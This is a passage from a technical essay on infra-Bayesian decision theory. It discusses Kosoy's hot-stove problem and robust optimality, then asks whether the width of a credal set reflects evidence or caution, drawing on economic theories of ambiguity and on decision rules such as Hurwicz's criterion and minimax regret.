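The learner that Kosoy and Pathak later designed for linear laws behaves much like this. In the simplified version without noise, the agent acts on the tightest law that fits its observations. Suppose it chooses how firmly to touch the stove, from $x = 0$ (no touch) to $x = 1$ (a firm touch). The outcome is a pair $(y_1, y_2)$ in a disk of radius 1, where $y_1$ is the burn and $y_2$ is the agent's luck, and the reward is $y_2 - y_1$. The true law sets the burn at $0.5x$ and does not constrain luck. Suppose the agent's luck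 is 0 when it first leaves the stove alone and 0.7 when it first touches it firmly. Under the tightest law that fits, luck rises with the firmness of the touch, so the agent expects a reward of 0.2 from a firm touch and 0 from none, and it touches the stove again.

The next time it does so and its luck is 0, the law that favored touching the stove fails. The agent now treats luck as free after every action. The worst-case reward is $-1$ for leaving the stove alone and about $-1.37$ for a firm touch, so the agent leaves it alone from then on, however good its luck becomes.

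The agent that Aryal and colleagues built would be even more careful. If its only hypothesis were the original stove law, the worst case would always be 11 for touching and 10 for leaving, so no amount of sunshine would change its choice. But the same method kept this agent from ever switching to the arm with the higher reward in the interval bandit.

### Robust optimality

Kosoy's point about natural algorithms assumes that the best policy for a plausible hypothesis is itself reasonable. Her example has two observations and two actions, with losses that add up:

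| | Loss |
|---|---|
| Observation $p$ | 0 |
| Observation $q$ | 1 |
| Action $a$ | 0 |
| Action $b$ | 0.1 |

Under the empty law, Murphy always sends $q$, and the best the agent can guarantee is a loss of 1 a round. It can do this by always taking $a$, or by taking $a$ except right after seeing $p$, when it takes $b$. Murphy still sends only $q$ against the second policy, because sending $p$ once would reduce the agent's loss by 1 and the $b$ that followed would add back only 0.1. The agent therefore never sees $p$ and never takes $b$. This makes the second policy optimal too, even though it would lose an unnecessary 0.1 after each $p$, so the example is a small version of the hot stove problem.

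To exclude such policies, Kosoy defined a robustly optimal policy as the limit of policies that are optimal when a little noise is added to the law. Suppose that in 1% of rounds a coin toss, rather than Murphy, picks the observation. The agent then sometimes sees $p$ whatever Murphy does, and taking $b$ after $p$ loses 0.1 without any benefit. Always taking $a$ is the only optimal policy however small the noise is, so it is the only robustly optimal one.

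She proposed requiring the agent to converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true law, or for laws increasingly close to it. This requirement would be stronger than a regret bound, and in the hot-stove story it would stop the agent from touching the stove.

Kosoy then withdrew the proposal because several laws can be true at once. In the earlier bets on odd bits, the open law and the law with a minimum of 0.6 could both be true. Under the first, the agent should never bet, and under the second it should always bet, so no agent can converge to both policies.

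She considered a weaker requirement, that for each true law the agent should converge to a policy that is robustly optimal for some refinement of it, meaning a law at least as narrow. But this permits too much, since the wasteful policy is robustly optimal for some refinements of the empty law, such as ones in which taking $b$ causes $p$. Requiring the refinement to be true doesn't help. Suppose $p$ in fact appears half the time, whatever the agent does. Then one true law has a single constraint, that if the agent takes $b$ after seeing $p$, it sees $p$ again with probability at least 1/2. Under this law, taking $a$ after $p$ lets Murphy send $q$ for certain, so $b$ is the better choice. The wasteful policy is therefore robustly optimal for a true law, yet it loses 0.55 a round in a world where always taking $a$ would lose 0.5. Such laws aren't unusual, since Appel and Kosoy's surrogate laws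 have a similar form.

The designer could instead use a law under which the observations don't depend on the agent's actions. Always taking $a$ is then the only robustly optimal policy for every refinement. To express this law, the theory would need a Murphy who can't see everything that happens, and Kosoy wasn't sure that the requirement would be consistent in that setting. She guessed that it would be consistent if the agent could randomize in a way that Murphy can't observe. But allowing such randomization would make it hard or impossible to represent situations like Newcomb's problem.

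She also questioned whether a theory should forbid such actions. Taking $b$ is dominated, because it is worse than $a$ whatever the observation is. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is dominated too, yet two agents who reason alike do better if both cooperate. If advanced agents ought to cooperate in such games, a theory should not forbid all dominated choices.

She tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may sometimes have to touch the stove, because it can never finish learning that the stove always burns. With a rich enough prior, there is always some possible way that touching it improves the rest of the world, so the agent has to keep checking. An agent with a perfect model of its environment wouldn't need to check, but it also wouldn't be surprised by good luck.

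Classical agents have a similar problem. A reader of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* concluded that even a weak requirement that an agent eventually behave optimally is too strong, because the agent has to try everything once to meet it, which can be fatal in a world with traps.

### What later work has settled

The later theorems don't settle whether a formal requirement can rule out wasteful behavior after good luck. Appel and Kosoy, and Kosoy and Pathak, still measure regret against the guaranteed value of the true law, so their bounds have the same gap as those Matolcsi studied. Kosoy and Pathak's open problems concern efficient learning and extensions to other settings, not robust optimality. *New paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, the announcement of Appel and Kosoy's results, describes an algorithm that computes beliefs and then acts on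 them. This fits Kosoy's picture of a natural algorithm, but its guarantee is still a regret bound.

Matolcsi and Kosoy also disagree about how much detail the laws need. Matolcsi suspects that an agent will avoid these failures only with a very broad class of very detailed laws, and doubts that such a class can fit inside an agent smaller than its environment. Kosoy thinks it is natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable. She argues that a version of the Solomonoff prior with limited computation almost works, and that the success of deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well across many fields, probably for some mathematical reason. She adds that an agent could reason about hypotheses symbolically, as people seem to do, instead of running each one.

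Kosoy and Pathak's tractable linear laws don't settle this disagreement. Without memory, they can't express even the simplest partial law for the square-free sequence, which is that every fourth bit is 0.

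## Whether the width expresses evidence or caution

A designer may leave a law wide because the evidence doesn't support a narrower one, or because a wide law makes the agent careful. Both motives can produce the same credal set. Someone who thinks the agent is too pessimistic may therefore be disputing either what the designer claims to know or how much caution the designer wants, and these objections need different answers.

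### Facts or wishes

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the question in comments on the 2020 post, where he gave the earlier example of another agent that chooses the odd bits of a sequence and seems to favor 1. He wrote that someone who dislikes risk might bet on a 1, but less than a Bayesian would, while someone whose beliefs are meant to reflect reality might have to admit Knightian uncertainty about the other agent, and would then never bet. Shah doubted that one set of distributions could both express a dislike of risk and reflect reality.

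Kosoy first replied with some mathematics. If an agent's belief is a credal set and it values money linearly, its best stake in a single bet is always everything or nothing. The full theory also allows measures whose weights don't add up to 1, and these can make a moderate stake the best one. In her example, an agent has 50 cents and can stake any part of it at even odds on a bit. Its belief contains two measures, one that puts a weight of 3 on the bit being 0 and one that puts a weight of 1 on the bit being 1. If the agent stakes $b$ dollars on 1, the worst case is

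$$\min\left\{3\left(\tfrac12-b\right),\ \tfrac12+b\right\},$$

which is highest at $b = 1/4$, where both terms equal 3/4. The agent stakes 25 cents.

Shah then asked what fact about the bit could make 3 the right weight. He felt they were looking for a set to rationalize a behavior, when they should have worked out the behavior from the facts.

Kosoy answered that a credal set is a claim about reality, namely that the true distribution lies inside it. If the claim is true, the agent has a lower bound on its expected reward, and if it is false, the agent has no guarantee. A more general belief gives a lower bound that varies with the true distribution. We can calculate this bound for her example. A value of $V$ means that the agent ends up with at least $V$ if the bit is 1 and at least $V/3$ if it is 0. If the bit is 1 with probability $p$, the agent's expected wealth is therefore at least

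$$pV + (1-p)\frac{V}{3} = \frac{1+2p}{3}\,V.$$

With $V = 3/4$, this is 75 cents when a 1 is certain and 25 cents when a 0 is certain. Kosoy compares such beliefs to fuzzy sets, which can contain something to a degree. Here the degree can be the factor $(1+2p)/3$, which rises from 1/3 to 1 as a 1 becomes more likely.

In her answer, the facts rule out credal sets that leave out the true distribution, but they don't determine the width. If a set contains the true distribution, so does every wider set, and the designer can therefore still choose a wide one out of caution. This choice matters less when the hypothesis class contains laws of many widths.

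Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem that starts from the desired behavior. Suppose a designer lists the lowest acceptable reward for each possible environment, then writes increasingly demanding lists, and wants the policy that satisfies the most demanding list possible. Under mild assumptions, some infra-Bayesian hypothesis makes the maximin rule pick that policy. This supports Shah's suspicion, since a hypothesis built this way encodes what the designer wants.

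### Risk aversion as a worst case

The mathematics behind Shah's worry is Legendre–Fenchel duality. Let $V(f)$ be the value an agent gives to a plan with payoffs $f$. If $V$ is a worst case over a set of distributions, it is concave, so an even blend of two plans is worth at least the average of their separate values. This is because Murphy has to choose one distribution for the blend but could choose a different one for each plan alone.

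Duality gives the converse. A concave curve lies below all its tangents, so we can recover it by taking the lowest tangent at each point. For a value that depends on many payoffs, each tangent consists of a weight for every outcome, written as a measure $m$, and a constant $b$. Hence

$$V(f) = \min_{(m,b)}\big[\,m(f)+b\,\big].$$

If higher payoffs never lower the value, no weight is negative. If an extra dollar in every outcome adds exactly a dollar to the value, the weights add up to 1. If doubling every payoff doubles the value, the constants are all zero. An agent that meets all these conditions acts as if it applied the maximin rule to a credal set.

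Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair but dislikes uneven payoffs. It values a bet that pays $x$ on heads and $y$ on tails at the average payoff minus a quarter of the gap:

$$\frac{x+y}{2}-\frac{|x-y|}{4} \;=\; \min_{1/4\,\le\, p\,\le\, 3/4}\big[\,px+(1-p)y\,\big].$$

A ticket that pays 1 on heads is worth 1/4 to this agent. It is worth the same to a second agent that doesn't mind uneven payoffs but knows only that the chance of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4. The two agents make the same choice in every bet on one toss. Kosoy's test also fails to distinguish them, because the interval contains the true chance of 1/2. But they differ in what they can learn. After a million tosses, the second agent could narrow its interval, while the first would still value the ticket at 1/4.

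Diffractor replied to Shah that all risk aversion can be interpreted as being radically uncertain about some part of the environment and assuming the worst about it. The duality permits this interpretation, but it is false of the first agent, which has no doubt about the coin.

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* deliberately works backward from behavior when the uncertainty is about the utility function. It starts with the way an agent should randomize, finds a concave score that this behavior maximizes, and then looks for the set of utility functions whose worst case gives that score. The last step is often difficult. The answer is known for quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the best few percent of its options, but the post's author doesn't know what uncertainty would lead an agent to use softmax, a common rule in which an option's probability grows exponentially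 with its score.

### What choices reveal

Economists meet the same difficulty when they infer people's beliefs from their choices. In an experiment by Fox and Tversky, 90 pedestrians in Berkeley were willing to pay an average of about \$41 for bets on the temperature in San Francisco and about \$25 for bets on the temperature in Istanbul, with the same prize of \$100. The bets came in pairs, and one bet in each pair won whenever the other lost. Any change in the odds that made one Istanbul bet less attractive would therefore make the other more attractive.

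The total value of such a pair depends on the interval's width, not its position. If the chance of red is between 0 and 1/4, a maximin agent values a ticket on black at 3/4 and one on red at 0. If it is between 1/8 and 3/8, the values are 5/8 and 1/8. Both totals are 3/4, which is 1 minus the interval's width. In *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity*, Hartmann and Kelsey (2024) propose the general principle that moving a set of distributions doesn't change how much ambiguity it contains.

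The width that an economist measures this way may still come from taste. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives the standard justification of the maximin rule. One of its axioms requires that if a person is indifferent between two bets, a blend of them is at least as good as either. Another requires that blending two bets with the same sure outcome never reverses a preference between them. Together with some routine conditions, these axioms imply that the person maximizes worst-case expected utility over a closed, convex set of distributions, and that their choices determine the set. The theorem uses no facts about what the person knows. It gives the interval from 1/4 to 3/4 for the agent with the fair coin.

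Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, tried to separate the two influences. They call a preference unambiguous if it survives blending both options with any third bet in any proportion. In Ellsberg's problem, the preference for red over black fails this test because it reverses when both tickets also pay on yellow. The unambiguous preferences determine a set $C$, such that one option is unambiguously at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high under every distribution in $C$. The value of an option $f$ is then

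$$a(f)\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[f] + \big(1-a(f)\big)\max_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[f],$$

where $a(f)$, between 0 and 1, measures aversion to ambiguity.

The maximin rule sets $a(f)=1$ for every option, the most averse attitude possible toward a given set, which supports the critics who call the rule extreme. But Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts every departure from ordinary expected value as a response to ambiguity, even when the person knows the odds. The method would therefore also assign the interval from 1/4 to 3/4 to the agent with the fair coin. *The a-MEU Model* also shows that with finitely many states, the axioms Ghirardato and colleagues propose for a constant coefficient permit only 0 and 1.

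An example in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2021) shows why the difference matters to an agent that learns. In it, two agents each have a set of distributions over three states, and every distribution in both sets makes states 2 and 3 equally likely.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of state 1 | 1/6 to 5/6 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Weight on the worst case | 3/4 | 1 |
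| Weight on the best case | 1/4 | 0 |
| Value of a ticket on state 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of state 1 after ruling out state 3 | 2/7 to 10/11 | 1/2 to 4/5 |
| New value of the ticket | 0.44 | 0.50 |

At first the agents make the same choices among all bets. Then both learn that state 3 did not occur and update each distribution by Bayes' rule. Agent A now prefers a sure payment of 0.47 to the ticket, while agent B prefers the ticket. A designer who adjusts the width to get the right caution today may therefore get the wrong behavior after the next observation.

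Frick and colleagues tell such agents apart by asking which comparisons they consider uncontroversial. They build on *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, which derives two rankings from a single set of distributions. One ranking requires agreement under every distribution, and the other follows the maximin rule. Both agents in the table would take the ticket on state 1 over a sure 0.3 if they had to choose. This choice is uncontroversial for B, since the chance of state 1 is at least 1/3, but not for A, since the chance could be 1/6. The designer of an artificial agent can avoid having to infer this difference by writing down separately what the evidence supports and how cautious the agent should be.

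### A separate setting for caution

Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, proposed a way to do this. Their decision maker starts with a set $P$ that contains the true distribution, according to the available information. The decision maker then shrinks the set toward a central point $s(P)$, called the Steiner point, and applies the maximin rule to what remains:

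$$\varphi(P) = (1-\kappa)\{s(P)\} + \kappa P.$$

The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, measures aversion to imprecision. A smaller $\kappa$ shrinks the information set toward its Steiner point, which for an interval is the midpoint. For the urn with at most 25 red balls, the information set runs from 0 to 1/4. With $\kappa = 1$, the ticket on black keeps its value of 3/4. With $\kappa = 1/2$, the set shrinks to the interval from 1/16 to 3/16, and the ticket is worth 13/16. With $\kappa = 0$, only the midpoint remains, and the ticket is worth 7/8.

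An infra-Bayesian designer who shrinks the agent's laws in this way loses the guarantee on which the whole defense of the theory rests. If the urn actually holds 25 red balls, the smaller interval is a false law, and the ticket wins three times in four on average, less often than its value of 13/16 implies. Gajdos and colleagues don't face this problem because they set out to describe preferences, which don't have to guarantee anything.

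Nehring (2009) objects in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that the central point depends on how we describe the possibilities. If we know nothing about an urn and list the colors as red and black, the central point gives red a probability of 1/2. If we then divide black into glossy and matte, it gives red a probability of 1/3, although we have learned nothing. The value of a ticket on red also changes unless $\kappa = 1$, in which case it is 0 under either description.

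Nehring also shows that the maximin rule follows from weaker-looking requirements. Suppose a person knows nothing about which state will occur, never picks a dominated option, chooses consistently from different menus, treats the states symmetrically however they are described, and is averse to ambiguity in Gilboa and Schmeidler's sense. The person must then follow a version of the maximin rule that compares two options only in the states where their payoffs differ. These requirements leave no parameter for milder caution. On this account, people facing ambiguity differ in how wide their beliefs are, and acting on the worst distribution is not paranoia.

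But Nehring doesn't think this makes the rule fully rational, because giving all the weight to one edge of a set seems a poor way to be robust. Nehring would rather leave some options unranked and choose evenhandedly among them, and accepts that the choices will then be inconsistent across menus.

### A world that is mostly indifferent

Even if the width correctly reflects what the agent doesn't know, the unknown parts of the world may not be adversarial. The forum participant who thought that undiscovered laws bind Murphy interpreted him as entropy, the tendency toward disorder. Disorder is usually bad for us, but some situations are worse than disorder. A student who gets fewer than 20% of the answers right on a quiz with five options per question would do better by guessing at random, and a minefield is worse than a wasteland. A random disturbance tends to improve such situations, while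 Murphy would make them worse.

An infra-Bayesian can reply that indifference is a fact about the world, so a law can express it. Suppose the agent faces 100 quiz questions and knows nothing about the subject. Under the open law, Murphy can make every answer wrong. If the correct options are placed at random, a second law is true, which gives each option a 1/5 chance of being correct and so guarantees 20 right answers on average. An examiner who avoids the agent's favorite options would make the second law false, but the agent can learn this from its marks. It can also protect itself by guessing at random, as long as the examiner can't predict its guesses.

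The quiz is an easy case because every question tests the law again. An accurate law is harder to write for harm that arrives unevenly or only once, as the attempts to cap average harm showed. When the designer can't write one, the objection still holds, because the agent treats an indifferent world as a hostile one.

### Changing the rule instead of the laws

Shah saw nothing in the theory that required worst-case reasoning. He suspected that best-case reasoning would give the same results after suitable changes, and that many other rules might work too. Kosoy agreed about one part of the theory, its representation of a perfect predictor. She and Diffractor give the agent an infinite reward whenever a prediction is wrong, so Murphy always makes the prediction come true. In a best-case version, a wrong prediction would bring an infinite loss, and the agent would behave the same way in Newcomb's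 problem.

The two rules differ in what they guarantee. If the actual environment $\theta$ obeys law $h$, then for every action $x$

$$\min_{P\in h(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[r] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\theta[r] \;\le\; \max_{P\in h(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[r].$$

The maximin rule raises the lower bound on the agent's reward, which the agent can count on, while best-case reasoning raises only the upper bound. In the bets on odd bits, an agent that held only the open law and reasoned from the best case could bet every time, since every bit might be a 1, and would then lose all 1,000 bets against the adversary.

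Minimax regret is less hopeful. It minimizes the largest shortfall from the best action for the actual environment. Kosoy pointed out that this rule reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. Let $V_\theta$ be the best expected reward available in environment $\theta$, with rewards between 0 and 1. Then

$$\min_x\max_\theta\big(V_\theta-\mathbb{E}_\theta[r(x)]\big) = 1-\max_x\min_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[r(x)]+1-V_\theta\big).$$

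The right-hand side adds a constant, $1-V_\theta$, for each environment and then applies the maximin rule. In the interval bandit, the constant is 0.3 when the arms pay with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4, and 0.2 when they pay with probabilities 0.3 and 0.8. With these constants added, always pulling arm 2 has a worst case of 0.7. The random policy described earlier, which pulls arm 1 with probability 3/8, has a worst case of 0.8125, so the maximin rule now picks the random policy.

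The reduction raises Shah's question again. The constants depend on the reward and on which actions are available, so the hypothesis no longer describes only the environment. If the designer changes the reward or the available actions, the hypothesis may change even though nothing else in the world has.

A compromise is to weight the best and worst cases. Leonid Hurwicz introduced this kind of rule in 1951 for situations with very little evidence, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. With a weight of $t$ on the best case, an option is worth

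$$t\max_P\mathbb{E}_P[r]+(1-t)\min_P\mathbb{E}_P[r].$$

Suppose an agent uses this rule for 1,000 odd bits and again holds only the open law. If it bets until it is 1 behind, it gains 1,000 in the best case and loses 1 in the worst, so it prefers this plan to never betting whenever $t$ is above 1/1001. Even slight optimism is enough to make it bet. But the rule ranks this plan equal to stopping after the first lost bet, which has the same best and worst cases. If each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.7, stopping after the first loss gains about 1.3 on average, and stopping when 1 behind gains about 229. The maximin agent that also had a narrower law gained about 400. Its extra law contained information about the cases between the extremes, which a weight on the best and worst cases can't supply.

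Kosoy also asked which decision rules allow an agent to learn. She considered rules that assign a value to the credal set over the agent's possible experiences. A class of laws is learnable under such a rule if one family of policies comes arbitrarily close to the highest attainable value under every law in the class. The class of finite-state laws whose states communicate stays learnable with any fixed weighting of best and worst cases. It also seems learnable with every rule under which widening a set never lowers its value, but Kosoy finds these rules uninteresting because the agent can in effect assume that nature cooperates.

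Rules that add two worst cases are not learnable in general. An agent using such a rule might add its worst-case income to its worst-case health, with Murphy free to choose a different distribution for each. Rules that add a worst case to a value that rises as sets widen are also not learnable in general, although particular weightings of best and worst cases are. Whether any other continuous rules are learnable is an open problem. If none are, Kosoy would regard this as a new justification for the maximin rule, since as far as she knows the axiomatic theories of choice have never used learnability as a criterion. Hurwicz's weightings would still be candidates, and the case for putting all the weight on the worst case would rest on the guarantee.
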